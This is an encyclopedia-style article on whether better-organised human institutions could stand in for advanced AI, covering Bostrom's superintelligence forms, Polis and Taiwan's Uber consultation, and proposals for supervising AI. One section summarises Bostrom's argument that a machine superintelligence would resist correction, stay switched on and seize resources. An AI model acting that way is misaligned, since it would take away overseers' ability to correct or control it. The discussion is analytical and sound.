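# Sentient government and institutions as an alternative to sentient AI

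## What the proposal says and the terms it needs

Some writers on politics and technology hold that better organised human institutions could do much of what people hope advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do. Imagine that doctors in several towns report an unfamiliar pneumonia to a national register. A statistician there sees that the cases cluster around one market, a laboratory identifies the virus, and the health ministry closes the market and pays for trials of two drugs. One of the drugs turns out to do harm, and the ministry withdraws its advice within the week. No single expert could do all of this, let alone as fast, and no advanced AI is involved. The institutions can do it because doctors have to report cases to the register, the ministry has money for trials, and a rule requires it to review its own advice.

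An institution here means a lasting arrangement of roles, rules and resources that coordinates people, such as a state agency, a firm, a court or a market. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), notes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. A shop worker can stop a thief on the spot, but the company made its contribution months or years earlier, when it put a worker there with instructions and a reason to act. A ministry that reacts to a virus within days likewise relies on registers, laboratories and emergency powers set up long before. The proposal is therefore largely about design and preparation.

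The phrase "sentient government" has no settled author or definition. "Sentient" here usually means perceptive and responsive rather than able to feel. Similar-sounding phrases refer to different ideas. For instance, *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, is about how to use AI to reinvent self-government, which is close to the opposite of doing without AI.

### Intelligence, agency and sentience

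Much confusion in this debate comes from treating these properties as one.

Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of tasks. A prediction market is modestly intelligent in this sense. People bet on elections, wars or harvests, and the prices combine what the bettors separately know into a forecast. The market itself has no goal, and there is no reason to think it feels anything.

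An agent is a system that forms representations of the world and acts on them to reach its goals. A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple agent because it maps the room, steers towards the dirty parts and returns to its charger. It can solve almost no other problems, and it shows no sign of feeling.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel like something, such as pain or pleasure. A newborn baby comes close to having only sentience, since it feels hunger and pain long before it can solve a problem or carry out a plan.

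Writers on superintelligence have treated sentience as separate from intelligence for decades. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and explicitly left open whether it would be conscious. The proposal can leave the same question open for institutions. Some theories of consciousness allow that a group could have experiences of its own, but a health ministry that spots epidemics early is useful whether or not they are right.

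Agency is harder to set aside. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) surveys the definitions of intelligence that AI researchers use, including an influential one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which measures intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, an institution would have to be an agent to be intelligent. Research on groups uses a looser definition. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) describes collective intelligence as how well a group copes with many kinds of task and problem, and gives elections, juries and prediction markets as examples. The proposal needs this looser definition because a group can meet it without having a single will.

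Neither definition covers the choice of good goals. Both treat intelligence as a means to whatever ends a system has, an assumption that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the instrumentality thesis. They object that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could equally count as part of intelligence, and that leaving it out is a value judgment. The objection matters more for governments than for most machines, because a state could use excellent information and quick responses to persecute a minority. Bostrom concedes the general point in a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, where he writes that a society with more collective intelligence need not be better off or even wiser, wisdom being the ability to get the important things approximately right.

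### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and describes three forms it could take.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, gives an example of the speed that organisations lack. A company will never write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it hires.

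A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that are beyond other animals. AISafety.info gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein discovered but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have. Nobody can run that experiment, so the example is only an appeal to intuition.

Collective superintelligence is the form of superintelligence relevant to institutions. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition as a system made up of a large number of smaller intellects, whose overall performance in many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Such a system does best at work that its members can divide up and do at the same time. It can be improved either by adding intellects or by organising the existing ones better. The proposal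 relies mainly on better organisation.

The definition does not require the smaller intellects to be human. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists large collectives of AI agents among four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Advocates of institutions therefore have to defend collectives made of people in particular.

Bostrom also holds that each form could in time produce the other two. The forms therefore share the same indirect reach, though they differ in what he calls direct reach, the tasks that each can do by itself. A sufficiently capable collective would not stay slow or unoriginal for ever. But the obvious way for a human collective to gain superhuman speed is to build fast machines, and it would then reach superintelligence through the technology it was supposed to replace.

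Present organisations do not meet Bostrom's standard. In his 1998 paper, he excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". An organisation can appoint a spokesperson, which weakens the example, but the spokesperson answers with one person's mind and cannot draw on the whole organisation's knowledge within seconds.

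The 2014 definition excludes existing organisations more simply, by setting the bar far above every existing cognitive system, including them. A participant in the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 5* found this odd, because if the threshold moves with whatever groups can already do, it is hard to see why crossing it should matter. The participant also argued that if something dramatic happens when a machine reaches a given level of ability, one would expect something similar when an organisation reaches it. Another participant replied that humanity as a whole is plainly superintelligent next to one person, but that Bostrom is really interested in a system outside humanity that could soon overpower everyone else.

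Genewein and colleagues informally describe artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. No large organisation today could meet that description. Much of the dispute over whether institutions are superintelligent is therefore about what to compare them with. A writer who compares them with a single person will reach a different answer from one who compares them with the best that groups can do now.

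### Three claims that writers often run together

The boldest claim is that institutions are already superintelligent. *Modeling Context, Collaboration, and Civilization in End-User Informatics* (2007) calls this "managerial superintelligence", meaning any institutional ability to model and manage that substantially exceeds an individual's. According to the paper, this ability does not require superintelligent managers and has been developing for at least a century. The economist Glen Weyl dates superintelligence back thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

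The claim is easy to accept if the standard is one person. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any member of its staff, as AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* observes. But the claim is false by definition if the standard is the combined intelligence of humanity, which Bostrom often uses as a reference point. Measurement could not easily settle the matter, since Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that anyone can turn this combined intelligence into a measurable quantity.

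The claim that institutions could become superintelligent is a prediction, and the evidence for it has to come from what reorganisation can achieve. Institutions certainly have room to improve. An article from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra says that parties, governments, firms, universities and health systems tend to be stuck in outdated models, and presents collective intelligence as a field that could help them organise thought better. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* reports that two decades of research have found many factors that help or hurt group performance, but no recipe yet for constructing a good human collective, because so many variables interact. Repairing outdated models would make institutions better, but it would not by itself bring them anywhere near Bostrom's threshold, which he thinks would take a very great degree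 of enhancement to reach.

The proposal's central recommendation is that societies should develop institutions instead of artificial minds. For this to be good advice, institutions must be able to provide enough of what people want from AI, be safer or fairer than AI, and manage without it while competitors use it. Admirers of institutional intelligence often don't go as far as recommending that institutions replace AI. For example, the abstract of Weyl's Berkman Klein Center talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, describes a hoped-for global superintelligence that people form together with their environment and their machines.

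Neither of these claims implies the other. A corporation could outperform its employees and still be unable to replace an AI system in, say, drug discovery. Someone who thinks artificial minds are too dangerous to build may recommend institutions instead without believing that institutions are or ever will be superintelligent, and may settle for governments that are much more competent than today's.

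### The danger that the proposal hopes to avoid

The recommendation rests mostly on the worry that a capable machine will pursue goals nobody chose and resist correction. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even filling the world with as many paperclips as possible. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and staying switched on, so the machine would have reason to stop people from altering it. The central conclusion in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's argument map of the book, is that a plausible default outcome of a machine superintelligence explosion is the extinction of human civilisation. The two theses support this conclusion when combined with the premise that the machine could bring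 the world's resources and people under its control. The argument does not require the machine to feel anything. Institutions seem to offer the capability while leaving the decisions to people, who can vote, resign or refuse an order, though AI Impacts lists as an open question how closely the control of institutions resembles the control of powerful AI.

### Four views

Supporters of the proposal hold that governments, firms and deliberating publics have much undeveloped capability, and that societies should build it up rather than develop artificial minds. Other writers see institutions and AI as parts of one system. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, for example, groups AI models with markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. More hostile critics argue that organisations already have abilities beyond those of humans and use them to do harm, so making organisations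 more capable could increase the harm. Sceptics who start from Bostrom's definitions argue that organisations fall far short of superintelligence, and that even very good ones could not do what a superintelligent machine would do.

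## The case for building more capable institutions

Supporters of the proposal start from what institutions already do. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research made the case in two talks, at Harvard on 19 November 2025 and at Columbia University on 1 December. He told the Harvard audience that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". That is easy to accept, but the number of people involved doesn't explain it. A thousand people in a stadium are not much more capable than ten of them, so the extra capabilities must come from how an institution connects its members.

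### Common knowledge and self-monitoring

Weyl's main explanation is common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone else knows, and so on. The Harvard Gazette reports that he illustrates it with the story of the emperor's new clothes. Every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody acts on it. When a child laughs out loud, the onlookers learn that everyone else has seen the same thing, and only then can they respond as a crowd. Similarly, workers who would each go on strike if the others did need to know that the others share their grievance.

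Someone can therefore weaken a society's ability to act together without deceiving anyone about the facts. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute, Weyl pointed to research on China's "50 Cent Army", which floods social platforms with distraction and division so that the public cannot form a shared understanding. He also cited social psychologists who find that people on Western platforms badly misjudge how much their political opponents tolerate violence.

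Weyl's other explanation is self-monitoring. In the discussion after the Harvard talk, he said it matters more that a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information according to an internal logic than that it completes a task as a human would. A hospital that counts its infections and tightens its hygiene rules when the number rises would qualify, and so would a village choir that hears itself going flat and corrects its pitch. The test identifies a kind of organisation and doesn't measure how capable it is. So when Weyl says that superintelligence already exists, he is not claiming that institutions meet Bostrom's standard, which is about performance.

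Weyl's case against autonomous machines rests on the same idea. He compares superintelligence to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, in which living things and their environment form one self-regulating system. He argues that digital systems separated from people "don't have the feedback to maintain homeostasis", the kind of stability a body has when it keeps its temperature constant. He adds that such systems are less useful because they are outside the processes by which people produce things.

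The claim that separated machines are dangerous is stronger than the claim that they are not useful. It is reasonable to fear a machine that nobody can correct, although separation is a matter of degree, since developers already train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. The claim about usefulness has become less convincing as AI has improved. Weyl, Evans and White (2026) write in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that the raw capability of AI now advances far faster than the institutions that should govern it, and they mention models that have begun to help build their own successors.

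That essay proposes a "reverse alignment", in which societies rebuild their institutions, skills and laws so that they can use AI safely. The term adapts "alignment", which AI researchers use for the match between what a system pursues and what people want or need. Without reverse alignment, Weyl and his co-authors expect productivity gains that never reach most workers, and governments that can monitor people cheaply while courts and legislatures fall behind. They draw on history to argue that societies can rebuild institutions on a large scale. At Bretton Woods, for example, 44 nations designed new institutions to stabilise the world economy after depression and war. Their cautionary example from India shows that an institution can become more capable and still treat some people worse. A national system of digital identity and payments brought hundreds of millions of people into banking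 there, but failures of its biometric checks denied some of the poorest their food rations and pensions.

### What supporters want from AI

The best-known supporters of institutional intelligence want AI inside human collectives, under the direction of the people there.

Audrey Tang, who led Taiwan's digital ministry, has made a bold case for institutions. In a speech in May, Tang (2026) said that superintelligence "is us", not something people build in a data centre. Tang also asked for "AI on tap, not on top", and compared good technology to a campfire that a small community tends. Two months later, Tang (2026) said that "we the people are truly the superintelligence". But elsewhere Tang speaks of "we the people with the AI" becoming superintelligent together, and likens the partnership to that between humans and dogs.

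Weyl and Tang call their programme Plurality, which is also the title of a book they wrote together. The name is a reply to "singularity", the hypothetical moment when AI becomes so powerful that people can no longer change its behaviour. The Jakarta Post's *AI is assistive intelligence can lead to better democracy* (2025) describes one use of AI that fits the programme. In what it calls broad listening, software translates and summarises what people say in real time, so that people of different languages, regions and generations can follow each other.

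In *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on the governance of new technology, argues that AI developers misunderstand intelligence when they treat it as autonomous. Human intelligence, she says, is social and cultural. She applies this to the worry that nobody can align a machine with "human values" because nobody knows what those are. She replies that people have always disagreed about values, and that they built legal codes, contracts, elections and markets to handle the disagreement. People will never find one set of goals for all of humanity through these structures, but they can use each one to decide what to do in its own area.

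In Siddarth's own example, a process that brought independent experts, auditors and panels into the design of an algorithm for matching kidneys to patients took ten years. She thinks such care suits a few decisions with very high stakes, and that most others need something faster. To speed institutions up, she suggests using language models to summarise and translate opinions and to draft statements on which people might agree. She also warns that better design will not be enough without coalitions that can stand up to concentrated capital.

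The computer scientist Sandy Pentland gives a reason to expect large gains from such work. In Stanford HAI's *Sandy Pentland* (2025), he says that bureaucracies still follow the model of eighteenth-century armies and that American democracy suited the small towns of 1780, where people knew their representative. He helped build deliberation.io, an AI-driven platform where residents of Washington, D.C. can share opinions and see those of others. When the city asked residents how government should use AI, they wanted agents that would fill out forms and deal with the bureaucracy for them.

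The nearest thing to a call for replacement is *How AI Fails Us* (2022), by Siddarth, Weyl, the economist Daron Acemoglu and others. It urges researchers and funders to turn from centralised, autonomous general intelligence to approaches that extend human cooperation, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy. This would take money and talent away from artificial minds but leave plenty of computing in place, and the paper counts personal computers and the internet among the successes of the cooperative tradition.

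Anyone who wants institutions to replace AI altogether must therefore rely on arguments from people who don't recommend replacing it. Some of those arguments still apply, because the mechanisms behind them need little or no AI.

### Kaizen and the choice of what workers know

Weyl's example from industry is Kaizen, the system of continuous improvement that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. In Kaizen, someone who can see the whole production process picks out the few facts about it that matter most at one point on the line. The workers there combine those facts with what they know from doing the job every day, and change how they do their own step. If workers at many points do the same, the whole factory improves without anyone redesigning it from above.

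Suppose a worker who fits rubber seals to car doors learns that most of the cars that fail the water test leak at the same corner of the door. The worker has long known that the seal stretches at that corner when the glue is cold, but had no reason to think it mattered before hearing about the leaks. The engineers at the water test knew about the leaks but couldn't see the glue. Warming the glue solves the problem.

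Choosing what to teach is the difficult part. Weyl says no firm can teach every line worker everything about making a car, so it has to "take a bet on what is the most important and relevant information". The bet can fail if managers choose the wrong facts or leave out the ones that would lead workers to question the pace of the line. Weyl uses Kaizen as an illustration and gives no figures for output or defects, so it supports the claim that well-chosen information makes a group more capable but doesn't show by how much.

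Kaizen also depends on a shared goal. Everyone at the factory can agree that a car door should not leak. Citizens often disagree about what a policy should achieve. Sending them well-chosen facts will not remove the disagreement, so a government first has to find out where they agree.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is an open-source web application for this purpose. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, who include its makers, explain how it works.

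An organiser writes a short prompt, such as a question about how to regulate a new service, and may add a few opening statements. Participants write short statements of their own, ideally with one opinion in each. The software shows these one at a time to other participants, who vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can't reply to statements, which makes it harder to pull the conversation off topic. Anyone whose view is missing can add it as a new statement.

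The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It removes participants who cast fewer than seven votes, because they would otherwise bunch together in the middle for lack of information.

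The software then turns the table into a map. A statistical method called principal components analysis finds the line along which participants differ most, then the line that captures most of the remaining difference. These lines become the map's two axes, so people who vote alike appear close together. A clustering method tries dividing the map into two to five groups, and the software keeps the number that best separates them.

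Finally, the software can rank the statements by their support across groups. It scores each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agree with it. For example, a conversation might have one group of 80 people and another of 20, with everyone voting on two statements.

| | Support in the group of 80 | Support in the group of 20 | Support overall | Shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
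| Statement A | 75% (60 people) | 70% (14 people) | 74% | 0.53 |
| Statement B | 95% (76 people) | 20% (4 people) | 80% | 0.19 |

Statement B wins an ordinary vote by 80 to 74. Statement A wins easily when the shares are multiplied, because a low share pulls B's product down. The actual formula adds 1 to the number who agree and 2 to the number who voted, so that a statement without votes starts at one half. With that adjustment, A still wins, by 0.51 to 0.21.

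The method protects minorities by giving each group the same weight whatever its size, but this means that one extra supporter in the group of 20 raises the score of Statement A about four times as much as one in the group of 80. A small group that votes together can also push any proposal down the list, including one that would remove its own unfair privilege. The ranking measures agreement, and people can agree on something false, so how often groups are right is a separate question.

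Weyl values Polis mainly for what people learn about each other, and he calls it "a vaccine, or cure, to a polarization attack". Participants can see on the map which opinions they share with the other side. This account is plausible, but Small and colleagues noted in 2021 that no study had yet examined how different ways of displaying results affect people's behaviour in a conversation.

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, has since brought a similar rule to a much larger public. It attaches a correction to a post only if people with different perspectives rate the correction as helpful. Weyl and colleagues write that people across the political spectrum trust these notes, and that the notes roughly halve the resharing of the posts they correct. This is good evidence that agreement across camps can slow the spread of misleading posts, though writing a law that both camps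 will accept is harder.

Polis does all this with fairly simple statistics, without an artificial mind. The version that Taiwan used in 2015 did not process language, which is why it worked in Chinese without changes. Developers have since looked at adding language models, which may prove useful. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes the benefits but warns that limits on how much text a model can process at once significantly affect the quality of the results.

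### Taiwan's rules for Uber

In 2014 protesters from the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's legislature for three weeks over a proposed trade deal with China. The government then asked g0v, a network of volunteer programmers and activists, to help it consult the public. The result was vTaiwan, a process in which citizens discuss an issue online, meet officials and interested parties, and then pass the results to the ministries. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, staff from the relevant agencies must take part. vTaiwan's first test was Uber, which had arrived in Taiwan in 2013 and angered taxi drivers.

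The Polis survey ran for four weeks in the summer of 2015. Small and colleagues count close to 2,000 participants, whom the organisers recruited by inviting taxi and Uber drivers and by posting and advertising on social media. Moderators cut unclear, irrelevant and repeated statements, and the software dropped people with few votes, which left 1,238 participants and 98 statements. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public*, instead give 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, while Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000 participants. On Moats and Tseng's figures, the average participant cast about 27 votes, so even after the moderators' cuts, well over half of the cells in the table must have held averages instead of votes.

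The participants split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. This division accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes, and the next largest, which related to attitudes to regulation, for only 6.2%. Most people in both groups wanted some regulation. The groups disagreed about whether Uber drivers were safer, but agreed that safety came first and that drivers should carry liability insurance. One of the most popular statements was that the government should use the challenge from Uber to improve ordinary taxis.

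These points set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August 2015, which the organisers streamed live. Shareable reports that, by Tang's count, 1,875 people attended in person or online, including representatives of Uber, the ministries, the largest taxi company in Taipei and a drivers' association. The transcript on archive.tw (2015) shows that transport scholars also took part. Uber agreed to review its insurance with the transport minister and to encourage its drivers to get professional licences. The taxi company promised better service in return for prices that could rise with demand.

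On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. That October, as the Taipei Times (2016) reported, the transport ministry set out rules for a new kind of taxi that customers could book only by telephone or online. Operators had to show passengers the driver's registration number, the licence plate, reviews and an estimated price. The new taxis did not have to be yellow, but their minimum fare could not be lower than a standard taxi's.

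In December 2016 Taiwan's legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million (about $780,000), a change that Fortune (2016) described as aimed at Uber. The authorities had already fined the company more than NT$66 million for 465 violations. Uber later worked through car rental firms, and taxi drivers protested again. The ministry responded with Article 103-1, known as the "Uber Clause", which banned that arrangement too from 6 June 2019. Taiwan News reported that violators would face fines of up to NT$90,000 from 6 October.

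Five days before that deadline, Uber's *A Path Forward* (2019) announced that the company would work with "multipurpose" taxi fleets, another English name for the kind of taxi the ministry had created in 2016. These taxis charge metered fares, and passengers deal with drivers mainly through an app (Taipei Times, 2019). Looking back, Tang describes Uber as a registered fleet that never charges less than the metered fare, and adds that the same law lets carers in rural villages form cooperatives that earn extra income by driving passengers.

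The outcome resembles what the participants asked for. They wanted insurance, fair rules and better taxis, and the law eventually brought Uber inside a regulated taxi system with the conveniences of an app. But this took four years, two changes in Uber's business model and a good deal of coercion. *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, by Taiwan's Public Digital Innovation Service, claims that vTaiwan "helped break an impasse" over Uber. That fairly describes the 2015 talks, but it would be a mistake to credit Polis with the final settlement, since taxi drivers' protests and the threat of fines also pushed towards it.

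### Small numbers, self-selection and non-binding results

Critics of the Taiwanese process object that few people took part, that participants selected themselves, and that the government could ignore them. The small number of participants is the least serious of these problems. Taiwan has about 23 million people, but the organisers stopped recruiting once they had at least as many participants as a typical opinion poll, and a poll of 1,200 people can be quite accurate if the pollster picks them at random.

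The organisers aimed their advertisements at people of different regions and both sexes, but they did not pick participants at random, and everyone who voted had chosen to take part. Uber's own published analysis of the poll shows how much this can matter. On one statement about safety, 81% of the people who had used Uber agreed, against 34% of those who had not. If opinions within each group stayed the same, about 72% of all participants would agree if four in five were users, but only about 43% would agree if one in five were.

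Polis partly addresses this problem because its ranking multiplies shares within groups. Suppose the groups of 80 and 20 in the earlier example swap sizes. Overall support for Statement B drops from 80% to 35%, but both statements' scores across groups stay almost the same. A campaign that brings in hundreds of extra Uber fans would distort the ranking less than it would a simple count of votes. But the method can't make up for a group that doesn't take part, such as older people who don't go online, and it can't show whether the taxi drivers who took part think like those who didn't.

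Organisers can also send the survey to a representative sample, which solves most of the problem if enough of them answer. Tang mentions a later survey of the same general type, by the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company OpenAI, which went to a statistically representative thousand people in the United States.

Moats and Tseng raise a problem that better sampling would not fix. They followed the Uber conversation day by day and found that the statements, and the order in which people wrote them, suggested more varied positions and more room for dialogue than two camps. On the map that Small and colleagues published, Moats and Tseng see one long spectrum that the software has cut in half. The software is designed to look for at least two groups, so it will divide even a public with no real division. This matters because the grouping affects whose agreement counts. If the software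 treated all 100 people in the example as one group, Statement B would rank first.

vTaiwan's results are also not binding, although ministries have to send staff. Uber's *Service Continues* says the ministry left drivers, rental companies, consumers and platforms out of the consultation when it proposed the 2019 change. Uber had an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint illustrates how a government can consult widely on one version of a rule and much more narrowly on the next.

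Defenders reply that governments have usually acted on the results. Noveck (2021) testified to the United States House of Representatives that over 80% of vTaiwan deliberations had led to decisive government action. Her source is a 2018 paper by Tang and others involved in the project, who have a stake in the process, and "action" can mean anything from a new law to something much smaller. Particular cases are more persuasive. According to PDIS, several hundred citizens used vTaiwan in 2016 to work out new rules for online alcohol sales within a few weeks, after talks between business and social groups had gone on for years and then broken down.

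Keeping the results advisory also makes sense because elected officials answer to the whole country, including people who never heard of the survey. If the results had been binding, 1,238 volunteers would have written the transport law for 23 million people, and self-selection would have been a far more serious problem.

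## The view that institutions and AI form one system

Weyl, Tang and Siddarth want institutions to use AI. Other writers go further and regard "institutions or AI" as a false choice, because the two do similar work and already depend on each other.

### What markets, bureaucracies and machines have in common

Danzig, a former United States Secretary of the Navy, gives a detailed version of this view in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He treats machines, bureaucracies and markets as inventions for handling more information than any one mind can.

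They manage this by discarding most of the information. A benefits office reduces a claimant to the answers on a form, a market reduces a harvest to a price, and a face-recognition program reduces a face to numbers. Each system then finds patterns in what remains, without explaining what causes them. Danzig compares this to using a barometer. Someone who has noticed that rain tends to follow a falling barometer can predict the weather fairly well without knowing why it rains.

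Working from so little information makes the systems fast and precise, but also easy to mislead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, risky mortgage bonds carried top credit ratings, and investors who relied on those ratings did not know what they were buying.

Danzig makes an exception for senior officials, who can think about causes and change the rules. He makes none for machines, and wrote in January 2022 that insight into causes was still exclusively human. This part of the comparison is now out of date, because AI models set themselves subgoals, check their results and drop approaches that fail. People still dispute whether this amounts to understanding causes, but "finding patterns" no longer describes it well. The comparison of inputs has held up better, since a model that assesses a claimant still relies only on the data it receives.

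### Supervising a machine like a junior official

Critics of AI often complain that it is opaque, meaning nobody can see how it reached a decision. Danzig points out that people routinely accept opaque systems such as markets, which nobody would need if they could predict the prices. He thinks the importance of opacity depends on what someone is doing with the system. A driver doesn't need to know how the gearbox works. Someone who has lost a claim for benefits mostly wants the office to have understood their case, and would take little comfort from an explanation of its calculations. But an officer deciding whether to fire at an aircraft a machine has classed as hostile needs to know when the machine tends to be wrong. Regulators need to know the most, and Danzig doubts they will ever see everything, since experts still miss security holes in ordinary software.

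Data links governments, markets and AI. Governments can order people to supply it, and markets reward people for revealing what they know through buying and selling. AI developers have mostly gathered data that others had already produced, or generated it through simulation. Danzig takes some comfort from this dependence, because even a superintelligence "knows nothing without data". But he also expects connected devices and simulated worlds to make machines less dependent on firms and governments, which would weaken his reason for comfort.

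Danzig's most practical conclusion is that a system that keeps learning, or that people use in situations nobody foresaw, should be supervised more like a newly hired official than like an ordinary machine. An agency trains and examines its recruits, but it also puts them on probation, audits their work, and then promotes or removes them. Engineers usually test a machine against a specification, approve it, and afterwards check mainly for wear. This works for a crane, which will do tomorrow what it did in the test, but it works badly when a system's behavior or uses can change after approval.

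A tax office could treat an AI system this way by first letting it approve only small refunds, with staff rechecking a sample every week. The office could raise the limit after a good year or take the work away after a bad month.

This kind of supervision needs skilled people, and Danzig complains that investment in developing AI vastly exceeds investment in training its regulators. He expects regulation to come after disasters, as it did in finance. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929 and tightened financial rules again after the 2008 crisis.

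### Large models as social technologies

Danzig grouped machines with markets and bureaucracies. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans make a stronger claim about today's large models. They argue that a large model is a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see it as a mind in the making.

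Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgment of the workers who rated the model's answers. The model condenses this material into something usable but loses much of the detail, just as a price condenses what many buyers and sellers know. Farrell and his co-authors think people imagine a mind behind the chatbot for the same reason they talk about what "the market" wants. They also argue that making the models larger will not turn them into agents.

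They concede that an artificial agent is possible in principle, but in 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from human abilities. The argument is easier to challenge now that developers build agents around large models by giving them goals, tools and memory. A year later, Evans himself co-wrote an essay about agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a task and then combine the results. No library catalogue can do that, and such a system is an agent even if the model inside it resembles a library.

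Farrell and Shalizi have since developed the comparison in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use the term "coarse-graining" for a simplified picture of something complex, and want researchers to ask what each one leaves out and who gains from the omission. Their best example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a more valuable grade. Farmers felt cheated, but found it hard to explain how such a technical-looking system was robbing them.

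Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over AI. These conflicts may be harder to resolve, because the farmers knew what a grade was, but often nobody can say which details a language model has discarded.

### From the Sumerian scribe to societies of agents

In a later essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply this thinking to the future of intelligence. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate people for longer than anyone's working life. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he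 was".

That is too strong if intelligence means solving many kinds of problem, since the accounts dealt with only one kind and the scribe could also raise children and settle quarrels. But the example shows that people can run a system whose effects go well beyond what any of them understands.

Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from mixtures of people and AI agents. One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, and large groups of both might work together. They think the popular picture of a single godlike machine is almost certainly wrong, and that policies to prevent one target something that may never exist.

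The historical argument has a gap. Every earlier leap had to rely on human brains, which hardly changed while people invented writing and law. Social organisation was almost the only thing that could improve. Developers can now improve individual machines as well, so the past is a poor guide to which kind of improvement will matter more. A future with many minds could also be dangerous. Evans and colleagues imagine eight billion people alongside trillions of agents, which would fit Bostrom's description of a collective superintelligence if the whole were capable enough.

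They propose keeping such a society in order through "institutional alignment". Developers currently align models largely by having people rate their answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for billions of agents. Human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. A court can function with many different people as judge, lawyer or juror, because each role comes with rules and the roles check each other. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI. For instance, a labour department's system might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's system might check whether the government's risk assessments are constitutional.

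An advantage of the proposal is that it doesn't require every agent to have good values. But checks work only if the checkers are independent. A judge and a defence lawyer have different training, employers and reasons to care about the result. If the labour department and the company both use systems built on the same model, the auditor may well miss the faults it should find. Evans and colleagues want government systems to have explicit values of their own, but this would help only if training can make those systems reliably different from the ones they check.

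### The "society of thought" study

Evans and colleagues also argue that even a single AI model reasons socially. They rely on an experiment with reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. Another AI model counted signs of conversation in the chains of thought, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of perspective or a clash between two views. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its chat counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. The gaps for QwQ-32B were 46 and 38 points. These figures are adjusted for the greater length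 of the reasoning models' responses.

The researchers tested the AI judge on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. It matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. So it can tell real speakers apart, though this doesn't prove that a chain of thought contains several speakers.

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation improves reasoning in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a feature, a recurring pattern of activity in the model, that appeared with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They then gave the model 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one such puzzle, the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Artificially strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

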